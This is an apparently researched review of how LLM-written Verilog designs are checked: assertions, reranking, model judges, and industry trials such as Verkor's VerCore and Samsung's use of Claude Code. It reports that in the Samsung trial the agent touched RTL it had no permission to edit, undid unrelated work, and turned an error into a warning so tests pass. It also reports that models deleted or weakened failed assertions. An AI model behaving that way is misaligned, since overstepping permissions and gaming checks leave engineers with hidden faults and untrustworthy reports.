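Qayyum and colleagues examined assertions that language-model tools had written for two modules of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The quality differed substantially between the modules. Two cases are too few to explain why, but the difference makes an average success rate a poor guide to how the tools will do on another module. The researchers propose checking every proved assertion for vacuity and analyzing every failed one to determine whether the error is in the assertion or the design.

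*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study in which 12 models wrote assertions for 342 modules from a hardware library used in manufactured chips. About 67% of the assertion files compiled. The table gives results for five of the models and the average of all 12. The "formal core" is the part of the design that the proofs depend on.

| Model | Proved, not vacuous | Proved vacuously | Planted faults caught | Formal core |
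|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 95.2% | 0.1% | 70.4% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.5% | 1.8% | 70.5% | 34.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.2% | 0.2% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 0.5% | 84.5% | 51.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 58.2% | 15.4% | 37.8% | 26.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 82.1% | 2.7% | 70.2% | 36.2% |

Vacuous proofs are now rare for most models. The bigger problem is assertions that are true but check too little. Qwen 3.6 Max had the highest proof rate but caught fewer faults than GPT-5.5, whose assertions failed more often. Coverage was much worse for modules built from many layers of smaller ones.

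Giving five of the models feedback from the proof tool improved all of these scores on average. But the models often deleted or weakened failed assertions, which raises the proof rate and can leave more faults undetected.

In a separate test, the models received a faulty module and a correct specification, with instructions to follow the specification. In the 211 cases that could be scored, at least one assertion failed on the faulty module 87% of the time. When the same assertions were run on the correct module, at least one failed 58% of the time, and an engineer would have to investigate all of these false alarms. The assertions missed the fault in 27 cases, perhaps because the model had described the code it was given rather than the specification.

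Assertions can still be useful while a model is writing a design. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), a language model writes one set of assertions for each task, and a tool checks ten candidate designs against it. A design that fails is revised once, based on the counterexample. The final score comes from the benchmark's own testbench, and on one benchmark also from an equivalence check. Keeping the score separate from the assertions matters because a model's assertions, like its testbenches, can share its misreading of the specification.

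### The reference and the prose

A formal proof compares a design with a reference design or a set of assertions, but no solver can prove that either one matches the prose specification. If whoever wrote the reference counter had overlooked the word "asynchronous", an exact check would accept every design with the same mistake and reject the correct counter.

People therefore have to compare the formal object with the prose, which is slow. Nie and colleagues had senior verification engineers review the 28 pairs of correct and faulty modules in their separate test. They did not extend the review to all 342 modules because that would have taken more labor than the project had available.

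## Judging a design without a trusted reference

An engineer with a new specification usually has no reference design or trusted testbench for choosing among a model's candidate circuits. Researchers have tried four substitutes: the model's own token probabilities, model-written tests, agreement between separately generated designs, and a model's assessment of the designs. All four have counterparts in research on prose.

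In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang and colleagues compared methods of all these kinds. They used nine models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, three small open models for general code and three trained on Verilog. Each model wrote ten designs for every problem in VerilogEval v2 and ResBench. Each method then picked one of the ten, a task called reranking, and the benchmark's hidden testbench checked the choice. The baseline is each model's score with a single answer. A method that picked a correct design whenever there was one would reach the model's pass@10 score.

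### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers who study prose use low probabilities as a sign that a model is unsure. The simplest version for code averages over the whole design:

score(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) · Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

Here *x* is the specification, *y* is the design and |*y*| is its length in tokens.

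Choosing the design with the highest token-probability score lowered six models' average on VerilogEval from 41.8% to 35.47% of problems solved, a drop of about 6 points. On ResBench, it lowered their average from 45.5% to 39.9%. Yang and colleagues compare the 35.47% with a baseline of 53.99%, a gap of about 18 points, but that baseline also includes three commercial models for which they had no token probabilities.

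Even the smaller loss may not be entirely due to the ranking. Each model generated its baseline answer by taking the most probable token at every step, but generated the ten candidates by random sampling, which can choose less likely tokens. A candidate picked at random from the ten might also have scored below the baseline.

The average token probability over a whole design is a poor measure because one wrong token hardly affects it. Suppose a decade counter takes 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99. For the other token, the comparison operator, it gives `==` a probability of 0.6 and `>` a probability of 0.3. The average (a geometric mean) is then 0.985 for the correct counter, which uses `==`, and 0.978 for the one with `>`, which wrongly reaches 10. An unusual signal name in the correct counter could easily reverse the order.

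Looking at the least certain tokens should work better. *EARL* (2025) found that uncertainty in Verilog was low for fixed grammar and high where the model had to choose how the circuit behaves. A small experiment in *DecoRTL* (2025) found that uncertainty peaked near errors, but was also high at the start of a module, where the model was choosing names. Names don't affect what the circuit does, so high uncertainty can be a false alarm.

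*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, though not in Verilog. Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python code, the average over all tokens scored 0.58, and a measure based on the single most uncertain position scored 0.77. But in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the uncertainty of correct and incorrect Python programs overlapped heavily, even when only the most uncertain 10% of tokens counted. A model that misinterprets a specification may still assign a high probability to every token it generates.

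### Tests written by a model

To check a summary, a model can write questions about the source document and see whether the summary and the source give the same answers. It can similarly write a testbench to check a circuit. A simulator can run the testbench without further judgement, but the model first has to work out the expected outputs from the specification, which is much the same task as writing the design.

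Models have often failed to write correct testbenches. *Towards LLM-Powered Verilog RTL Assistant* (2024) reports that a manual review of 29 model-written testbenches found only 11 fully correct. Ten of those 11 led to correct designs.

Later systems try to make the tests more reliable. In AutoBench, described in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, a model writes Verilog to drive the design's inputs and Python to check its outputs, since models generally write Python better than Verilog. Its successor, CorrectBench, runs each testbench on several imperfect designs for the same specification. According to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), if most of the designs fail, CorrectBench treats the testbench as suspect and has the model revise the faulty part. In *PRO-V-R1* (2025), a judge model examines each failure to determine whether the design or the test is at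 fault.

Yang and colleagues compared model-written tests with the hidden testbenches. Tests from their own generator passed 12.8% of the faulty designs on VerilogEval and 6.6% on ResBench, and failed 47.3% and 49.6% of the correct ones, respectively. Only 82% of the generated testbenches compiled on VerilogEval and 75% on ResBench, which probably accounts for some of the false failures.

Tests from a stronger model helped weaker models. Yang and colleagues tried CodeT, a method from ordinary software that groups designs with the same test results and scores each group by multiplying the number of designs by the number of tests they pass. When each model wrote its own tests, the average score on VerilogEval was 54.70%, barely above the baseline. When GPT-5 wrote the tests for all nine models, the average was 59.19%, but GPT-5's own score fell from 85.90% to 78.21%.

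### Agreement between designs

In question answering, a method called self-consistency samples several answers and takes the most common one. This is easy if the answers are numbers or names. Full sentences are harder to count, because "She moved in 2020" and "The move was in 2020" mean the same thing in different words.

Semantic entropy, which comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how spread out the groups are:

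SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests the model is guessing.

The language-inference models that researchers often use to compare meanings in prose, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, fail on code. When Bouchard and colleagues applied one to programs, it put almost all of them in the same group, regardless of what the programs did. With one exception, the resulting entropy scored between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. They then had a language model decide whether two programs would give the same outputs, which raised the score to between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python but only to between 0.63 and 0.70 on Java.

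Running the programs is more direct. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of specific inputs, and its method gives no answer if the entropy is too high.

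A simulator can group circuits by behavior in the same way. Suppose a model writes ten decade counters, of which seven return to 0 after 9 and three go on to 10. If each group's share is its probability, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61. Counters that test `q == 4'd9` or `q >= 4'd9` belong in the first group despite their different code, while those that test `q > 4'd9` belong in the second. This comparison needs test inputs but no expected outputs, so it avoids the hardest part of writing a testbench.

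The simulation inputs still have to expose the differences between designs. In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 Coder each write five designs for tasks from CVDP, the large NVIDIA benchmark. They grouped designs that behaved the same in simulation and looked at the tasks where the largest group included designs from all four models. These groups were correct for 43% of the tasks with inputs from Claude, compared with 84% with inputs from Gemini or GPT-OSS. For one data encoder, four faulty designs were grouped with sixteen correct ones because Claude's inputs didn't expose the faults.

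Alvanaki and colleagues then replaced simulation with formal equivalence checking, which needs no test inputs. All four models produced equivalent designs on 19 of the 70 tasks, and 18 of those 19 groups of designs were correct. When only three models had to agree, 20 of 23 groups were correct. Choosing the largest group for each task, regardless of which models' designs were in it, gave correct designs for 44 of the 70 tasks.

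This is good evidence that proven agreement between different models helps identify correct designs. But with only 19 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 99%, so the advantage over the better simulations is uncertain. The method also accepted only 18 of the 44 tasks on which the largest group was right. These were probably the easier tasks, where an engineer needs the least help.

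### Models as judges

A language model can also read the specification and the code and judge whether the code meets the specification. Developers already use models to grade chatbot answers, and sometimes ask a model whether its own answer is true. The model can detect a fault that no test triggers, but it has to infer the circuit's behavior from the text.

Alvanaki and colleagues had the same four models judge all the designs. About 56% to 60% of each model's designs were correct.

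| Judge | Correct designs accepted | Faulty designs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 6.1% | 1.1% |

The two strict judges rarely accepted a faulty design, but mainly because they rejected nearly everything. The results also depended on which model wrote the code, with Gemini accepting 10.5% of Qwen's faulty designs and 47.9% of GPT-OSS's. These judges are now old, and newer models may well do better.

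Judges can also be inconsistent. Yang and colleagues show a judge giving opposite verdicts on two counters with identical waveforms, citing "correct synchronous design" for one and "potential timing issues" for the other.

To measure this, they took pairs of designs for the same problem that both passed every hidden test. Their judge, a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Verilog, evaluated each design three times, and each design's score was its share of "yes" verdicts.

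| Result | VerilogEval v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with opposite majority verdicts | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Pairs with different scores | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| Pairs of identical code with different scores | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Problems where a faulty design outranked every correct one | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Some disagreement could be legitimate, since two designs that pass the same tests may still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover. This can't explain disagreement about identical code. With one reading, the rates of opposite verdicts were 7.5% and 12.8%. Taking three readings reduced opposite verdicts but did not eliminate them.

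Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EstRTL*, take a different approach. A model reads the generated code and writes down the requirements that it seems to meet. The system then compares these with the original specification and adds up four scores:

- similarity between individual words in the two texts
- similarity between the texts as a whole
- the share of key nouns and verbs that appear in both
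- a language model's own rating of the code, made with the other scores in view

The system rescales the total and accepts designs that score at least 0.54. It has the model rewrite very poor designs and correct the ones that narrowly fail.

Xiong and colleagues tested their check on VerilogEval. Of the designs it accepted, 78.7% to 88.9% were correct, depending on the model that wrote them, and it accepted 68.6% to 76.8% of all correct designs. For DeepSeek-Chat, it accepted 72 correct designs and 9 faulty ones, and rejected 33 correct ones. With rewriting and correction, the whole system raised the pass rates of four general models by 3.2 to 9.0 points. Xiong and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold on the same problems, which would make the check look slightly too accurate, although the results changed little at nearby values.

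Comparing descriptions has the same weakness as comparing meanings. "Returns to 0 after 9" and "returns to 0 after 10" are almost the same sentence. The keyword score counts nouns and verbs, so it would probably not change. It would also not reflect the difference between "asynchronous" and "synchronous", which are adjectives. For such details, EstRTL must rely mostly on the language model's rating.

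### Combining tests and judgements

Tests give the same result every time but miss whatever they don't exercise. Judges consider the whole design but are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a system called EAHC, which works in five steps:

1. A model writes five tests from the specification, without seeing any of the designs. It gets five similar examples from a library of about 53,000 testbenches.
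2. A simulator runs all ten designs on the tests and records which tests each design passes.
3. The system groups designs with the same pattern of passes and failures.
4. The judge scores every design without seeing the test results, and each group takes the highest score among its members.
5. The system combines the two scores, picks the best group, and then picks the design in that group that the judge scored highest.

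The combined score for a group is

*S* = 0.6 · (share of tests passed) + 0.4 · (highest judge score)

Here is how it might work for ten decade counters:

| Group | Tests passed | Highest judge score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct counters and two with a synchronous reset | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Three counters that reach 10 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.61 |
| One counter that ignores the enable | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.36 |

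In this example, no test lowers the reset between clock edges, so counters with the wrong kind of reset end up in the first group with the correct ones, and the judge has to tell them apart. In the experiments, about a quarter of the groups mixed correct and faulty designs.

When each group gets a single score, the choice of group no longer depends on which of several equivalent designs the judge prefers. But using the highest score in the group lets one wrong verdict lift the whole group. If the judge had approved one of the counters that reach 10 in all three of its readings, and had approved no design in the first group more than twice, the second group would have won by 0.88 to 0.87. Using the average score still gave slightly worse results overall, because it penalized correct groups when the judge scored some of their designs too low.

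The table shows average pass@1 over the nine models.

| Method | VerilogEval v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no reranking | 53.99% | 53.18% |
| CodeT with GPT-5's tests | 59.19% | 63.29% |
| EAHC's tests alone | 57.98% | 62.50% |
| EAHC's judge alone | 62.77% | 63.10% |
| Judge sees the test results | 60.61% | 63.69% |
| EAHC, tests and judge kept separate | 65.10% | 68.25% |
| Perfect choice among ten | 71.30% | 77.78% |

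EAHC closes more than 60% of the gap between taking a single answer and choosing perfectly among several. The judge did worse when it could see the test results. Yang and colleagues found that it tended to approve whatever had passed and reject whatever had failed, even when the tests were wrong.

EAHC mainly helped weaker models. On VerilogEval, it raised OpenCoder's score from 31.41% to 50.00% but lowered GPT-5's from 85.90% to 83.97%. Every other reranking method tested also lowered GPT-5's score on that benchmark. Yang and colleagues say that EAHC was the best reranker in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. From their results, the number appears to be 14, because a method that compares the specification with the code by text similarity scored 84.62% for GPT-5 on VerilogEval, higher than EAHC.

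EAHC takes 15 to 20 seconds per problem on one graphics card, compared with about 2 seconds for a single answer. With a weak model, the large gain justifies the short delay. The evidence for using it with a model as strong as GPT-5 is mixed, though the score on ResBench rose from 73.21% to 76.79%.

### When everything agrees and is wrong

The decade counter's specification says that it returns to 0 "after 9". Suppose a model takes this to mean after nine clock edges. Its design then returns to 0 from 8, and its test expects 0 after nine enabled edges:

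```verilog
// Design
if (q == 4'd8)  q <= 4'd0;
else            q <= q + 4'd1;

// Test, after nine enabled clock edges from reset
if (q !== 4'd0) errors = errors + 1;
```

A design based on a misreading of the specification can still pass. If eight of ten designs share the misreading, they form the largest group, and an equivalence checker can prove that they behave identically. A judge with the same reading approves them. EstRTL might describe the code as "returns to 0 after 9 clock cycles", which is very close to the original wording. The token probabilities may also be high, since the model's uncertainty is low.

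The two correct counters show 9 after nine edges, so they fail the test. If they pass three of five tests and get one approval out of three, EAHC gives them a score of 0.49 and the wrong counters a score of 1.00. CorrectBench would not catch the faulty test either, because most of the designs pass it.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the tests and the judge fail together, using the 533 VerilogEval cases in which the ten designs included both correct and faulty ones. Used alone, the tests led to a faulty choice in 38.1% of cases and the judge in 24.8%. Both were wrong in 16.1% of cases, 1.7 times the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rate was highest for state machines, at 25.8%. Yang and colleagues note that specifications for state machines often omit details such as reset polarity.

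Some problems are hard for both methods, so not all of these joint failures come from a shared misreading. EAHC also uses the same trained model to write the tests and to judge the designs, so failures might overlap less in another system.

Using different models helps, but they can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, and all four got the same six wrong. The sample is small, and the questions were multiple choice, which makes it easier to agree by chance. Two circuits are much less likely to match by chance. Still, Alvanaki and colleagues found 19 tasks on which all four models they tested agreed, and in one of these the designs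 were provably equivalent but failed the benchmark's tests.

When the specification itself is poor, agreement between designs adds little. On the damaged VerilogEval descriptions of Zhao and colleagues, choosing the largest group of designs with the same simulated outputs raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score only from 39.2% to 41.6%. The score rose to 47.7% when the system also found a test on which the two largest groups gave different outputs and asked an engineer which output was right. On larger designs made of several modules, the score rose from 34.2% to 42.4% with agreement alone and to 49.8% with the question added.

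For the decade counter, the system would prompt an engineer to choose whether the output should be 0 or 9 after nine enabled edges, which the engineer can do in seconds. But if all ten counters return to 0 from 8, they form a single group, and there is no disagreement for the engineer to resolve.

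## What the errors mean for chips that get built

A wrong comparison in a decade counter is easy to fix while the counter is still code, but after manufacture it requires a new version of the chip, a workaround or a recall.

### Why a fault in silicon costs so much

A factory builds a chip in layers, projecting the pattern of each layer through a mask, which works a bit like a photographic negative. After tape-out, the release of the finished layout to the factory, any change to the logic changes the pattern, so it requires new masks and another production run, known as a respin. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the price of a mask set for a 3-nanometer chip at tens of millions of dollars and warns that a single respin can wipe out a whole product cycle. Engineers can sometimes repair a small fault more cheaply by rewiring spare gates, which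 requires new masks only for the wiring layers, but the new chips still take months to arrive.

Software can compensate for some faults. If the counter that reaches 10 divides a clock by eleven instead of ten, a program that measures time with that clock can multiply its result by 1.1. But if the same clock sets the speed of a serial port, the device at the other end will misread the data, and the program can't correct that with a calculation. Using a synchronous reset instead of an asynchronous one may be harmless if the board holds the reset low until the clock has ticked, but not if the product has to reset while the clock is off.

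Recalls are rarer. The best-known case is Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, which gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a lookup table was missing entries. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

### How often chips need a second version

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. The usual source for its frequency is a survey that the Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells chip-design software. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of the 320 participants working on custom chips, or about 16 people, reported first-silicon success, compared with 14.4% in 2024.

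The long-run figure used to be about 30%, and Siemens reported 24% for 2022. Some of the fall from 24% to 14% may be an artifact of a change in how the survey recruited participants between the two results. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited in the same way, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) calls 2024 the clearest basis for comparison. But an especially large number of the 2026 participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

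Siemens also has a commercial interest in presenting verification as difficult. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* states that the 2024 survey left out the account team's customer list to avoid bias. This helps reduce bias in who took part, but not in which findings the report headlines.

Bad RTL code is only one cause of respins. SemiWiki reported that logic or functional flaws accounted for about half of the failures in the 2022 survey. Design errors were the leading cause of those flaws, and changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were also common. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that functional flaws were still the leading type in 2024, but their share was stable or falling while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security grew. Siemens still lists functional errors as a major cause of respins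 in 2026, alongside firmware, power, clocking and timing.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, says that 70% of respins are "design errors due to changes in the spec", and then explains this as somebody misunderstanding the specification. But an engineer can understand a specification perfectly and still have the wrong circuit after the customer changes it, so the 70% is not a good estimate of how often people misread specifications. Schirrmeister adds that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, which makes a low first-time success rate less alarming than it sounds.

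All these figures describe chips in general, whether people or AI wrote the code, but they give an idea of the standard that AI-written code has to meet. Experienced teams that spend about half their project time on verification still usually need a second attempt.

### Rewriting a circuit that already works

The strongest evidence that AI-written circuit code can reach manufacture comes from a task whose results were unusually easy to check. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and in hardware from AMD. The models rewrote AMD's existing circuit code, Synopsys tools checked that each rewrite left the behavior unchanged, and some of the changes went to manufacture.

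When a model rewrites an existing design, the old design is the reference. An equivalence checker rejects any rewrite whose outputs differ from the original's, so the model can be completely wrong about what the circuit is for and do no harm. A failed attempt uses some computing time, and the model can try again. The same check also preserves any mistake in the original, so if the old counter wrongly reached 10, every accepted rewrite would too.

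A new circuit written from prose has no earlier design to compare it with. OpenAI also tested its models on processor design, using a benchmark of 9,881 runs on two cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. OpenAI notes that designs built from written requirements could omit features.

When the goal is a small, fast circuit, a design that omits required logic can look like an improvement. A decade counter without enable logic is smaller than a correct one, and it passes any test that keeps the enable at 1. A processor that lacks an instruction may also look better if the test program never uses that instruction. The AMD work is therefore good evidence about optimization but rather weak evidence about designs that start from a written specification.

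OpenAI and Synopsys plan to build a specialized model that would also operate the design tools for engineers, as Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. When a model both rewrites the circuit and sets up the equivalence check, an engineer would still want to control the check's assumptions about the inputs, or at least read them, because the result depends on them.

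### A processor from 219 words

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system of AI agents from the startup Verkor that turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a complete processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. The requirements were a simple RISC-V core that processes instructions in five stages, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The fastest version reached 1.48 GHz. Its score on CoreMark, a standard test of processor speed, is about that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

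The agents first wrote a design proposal, which had to settle details that the 219-word requirements leave open. For instance, the proposal starts the processor at hexadecimal address 2000, which isn't in the requirements but may come from a supporting file. The agents then reviewed their own plans. One review of the multiplier listed two major concerns but gave the verdict "approve with minor concerns".

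The system did not rely on such reviews. Each module had its own testbench. The agents then ran whole programs on the finished processor and on Spike, an existing simulator that defines what each RISC-V instruction should do, and compared the register contents and memory accesses.

This comparison exposed a serious bug. A five-stage processor has already fetched the next instruction by the time it carries out a jump, so it has to cancel that instruction, which an early version of VerCore failed to do. When a test program jumped from address 2008 to address 2020, the instruction at 200c ran anyway and wrote a value to register x5, whereas Spike's next write was to register x2. The agents searched the recorded signals, traced the wrong value to the faulty cancellation logic and proposed a fix.

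Spike makes this much better evidence than a model's own tests would be. If the agents had misread the RISC-V manual and built the same mistake into both the design and the expected results, Spike's results would still have differed from the design's. But Spike covers only the instructions, so it can't confirm that the connections to the memory caches have the right timing. Running a set of programs, even long ones, also falls far short of proving the design correct.

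Krishna and colleagues report that the models sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another. In one case, a model concluded that fewer dependent lines would shorten the critical path, the slowest chain of logic between two registers, which limits the clock rate. This is wrong because a single line such as `a + b + c + d` can describe three adders in a row, while ten lines can describe gates that all work at once. Reports from the timing tools eventually led to corrections, and Krishna and colleagues say the mistakes slowed the work but did not make the processor give wrong results.

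The researchers could read the models' reasoning, which is more direct evidence of habits carried over from software than finished code is. But they give examples and no count, so it is hard to know how common the problem was.

The models also made poor architectural choices. When the design first missed its timing target, they began rebuilding the pipeline with more stages before looking for a simpler cause. The requirements had to be very precise. Without the line about cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches. An engineer would have known, even without that line, that the customer didn't want this.

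Nobody has manufactured VerCore. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, Verkor validated it only in simulation, and the layout uses an academic design kit for a 7-nanometer process. Tom's Hardware reports Verkor's estimate that a production-ready chip would still take five to ten experts. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams that now put 100 or more people on a single design will be able to finish the most complex designs in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 now. Verkor has a product to sell, and a small five-stage core is limited evidence for this forecast, although Krishna and colleagues say the system also resolved problems in a far larger 13-stage processor.

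### Samsung's trial of Claude Code

Established chipmakers use AI agents too, with people checking the results. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* relays an August 2026 report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz. Samsung's chip-design division, System LSI, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its software developers in May and later extended it to chip design and verification. One verification project that should have taken more than a month took about two days.

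In another project, Samsung needed to verify the internal data connections of a customer's chip, but the RTL code for the memory controller was late. Claude built a test environment with placeholder blocks for the missing code, so engineers could start looking for errors early. But a placeholder contains a guess about how the real controller will behave, so engineers have to rerun the tests once the real code arrives.

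The agent also made mistakes of a different kind from a misread specification. It tried to change RTL code that it had no permission to touch. It undid finished work unrelated to its task. And in one case it downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error. In a testbench for the decade counter, the same move would look like this:

```verilog
// Before
if (q !== q_ref) $error("wrong count");

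// After
if (q !== q_ref) $warning("wrong count");
```

Both versions print a message when the counter reaches 10. But scripts that run thousands of tests overnight often count errors and skip warnings, so the second version would pass and the summary would not show that anything had changed.

This resembles the cheating on tests that researchers have documented in software. The evidence is a single secondhand report, and the agent worked on software as well as circuits, so the message may not have come from a hardware test. It is still a good reason to keep the tests, and the rules for passing them, where the agent can't edit them.

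Samsung's engineers inspect everything the agent produces before using it elsewhere. This is cautious, but it limits how much time they save. If the agent cuts a month of work to two days, inspection may become the slowest part of the job.

### A slowdown that begins at iteration 238

A mistake can also leave every output correct. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents develop a simple RISC-V core into a much faster one. A person set the goals and approved the work, and the agents wrote and tested the code. The final core can handle three instructions at once and run later instructions before earlier ones.

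At one point the agents changed how the core predicts which instructions will come after a branch. The new version used fewer clock cycles than the old one in a short test of 10 CoreMark iterations, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations.

| CoreMark iterations | Clock cycles compared with the old version |
|---|---|
| 2 to 237 | 2.62% fewer |
| 239 to 2,000 | 10.29% more |
| All 8,000 | 9.98% more |

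The fault was in another part of the core, which decides when a load (a read from memory) has to wait. If a load runs before an earlier store (a write to memory) to the same address, it reads an old value and has to be repeated. The core records such a load and makes it wait next time. In this case, it recorded a setting that made the load wait for all earlier stores to finish. The load then never had to be repeated, so nothing triggered an update to the setting, and the load kept waiting. Clearing the setting removed the sudden slowdown in a 400-iteration test.

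Comparing results with an instruction simulator would not find this, because the program still computes the right answer. Coverage would help little, since the lines involved had run. A longer test would find it, but only if it ran for more than roughly 300 iterations. Based on the percentages in the table, the early savings offset about 60 iterations of the later losses, so any shorter test would have favored the worse design.

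Simulating all 8,000 iterations took 3.91 hours. Itoh and Kadomoto also ran the design on an FPGA, which took 24.5 minutes including preparation. Two FPGA runs were enough for an agent to reject the change, and the full simulation confirmed the result more than three hours later. Engineers have long tested designs on FPGAs before a tape-out, but this testing matters more when agents produce many candidates to choose from. In the recorded part of this project, they produced 29.

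Whether the slowdown counts as a hallucination depends on the specification. The slower core meets a specification that demands only correct results, but may fail one that sets a speed.

### Security weaknesses

Functional tests check that a circuit does what it should. An attacker is interested in what else it does. Suppose a block has two readable registers, a status register at address 0 and a secret key at address 1, and the specification allows reads of the key only while the block is unlocked. A model might write this:

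```verilog
always @(*)
  case ({unlocked, addr})
    2'b00:   data_out = status;
    2'b10:   data_out = status;
    2'b11:   data_out = key;
    default: data_out = 32'bx;
  endcase
```

The one remaining case is a read of the key while the block is locked. The code assigns X, which a simulator treats as unknown and a synthesis tool can replace with any value. The simplest circuit leaves out `unlocked` and outputs the key whenever the address is 1, so anyone who reads that address on the finished chip gets the key, even while the block is locked.

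Tests of the three permitted reads all pass. In simulation, the forbidden read returns X, which looks harmless because it isn't the key. An equivalence check between the code and the gates can also pass, since the code allows any value for that read. Replacing `32'bx` with `32'd0` fixes the flaw, and the right test for it is to try the forbidden read on the synthesized gates.

Ashish Darbari, who heads the verification company Axiomise, warned of this general problem in Semiconductor Engineering's article. Human engineers add X values to save power, which lets the synthesis tool make choices that can expose parts of the design to people who shouldn't have access. A model may be more likely to make this mistake if its training rewards only passing tests, because the version with X values passes as many tests as the safe one.

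The Siemens surveys have tracked security flaws as a cause of respins since 2020. These flaws declined as a cause in the 2022 survey and rose again in 2024, and Siemens describes them as more visible in 2026. Because a respin means that somebody found the flaw, these numbers don't include security flaws that nobody notices before a product ships.

### Independent checks and cheap ones

Companies usually have one group of engineers write a design and another verify it, because two people who read the specification separately are less likely to misread it in the same way. Clarke reports that some demanding fields have as many as five verification engineers for each design engineer.

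The case for keeping design and testing separate is the same for AI-written designs, and perhaps stronger, because a model's tests tend to repeat its own misreadings. A second model is only partly independent of the first.

One argument for AI-written tests is that error cases would often go untested without them. Darbari says that Axiomise repeatedly finds bugs in error cases within the first two or three weeks of a project, which are there because the designers ran out of time. AI agents can write tests for these cases with little effort, and they can start before the design is complete, as in Samsung's project. Even if some of the tests are wrong, they might catch more errors than AI-written code adds.

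According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants in the latest survey use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods. Participants most often report higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits, and trust is one of the main barriers. These are impressions, and they don't establish that the chips have fewer bugs. First-silicon success fell over the same two years, but the chips also became more complicated, so the decline doesn't establish that AI led to more bugs.

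A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a design has 100 errors, 20 of which come from misreading the specification. Engineers with limited time catch 85% of all errors. Tests written by the model that produced the design catch only 10% of the misreadings, because the tests usually contain the same misreading, but they catch 99% of the other errors.

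| Who tests the design | Ordinary errors left | Misreadings left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| The same model | 0.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Both | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With only 5 misreadings among the 100 errors, the model's tests would miss about 5 errors and the engineers' tests would miss 15. Under these assumptions, the model's tests alone do better than the engineers' as long as fewer than about 16 of the 100 errors are misreadings. The reply therefore holds for careless mistakes but not for shared misreadings, and which matters more will vary by project. Using both sets of tests is far better than using either alone, if the engineers' misses are unrelated to the model's.

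The calculation also suggests that engineers add much more by reading the specification themselves and writing down a few expected results before they see the model's code than by rechecking things the model tests thoroughly, such as whether an adder adds. For the decade counter, two lines would be enough: the output after nine enabled edges is 9, and a reset between clock edges clears it immediately.

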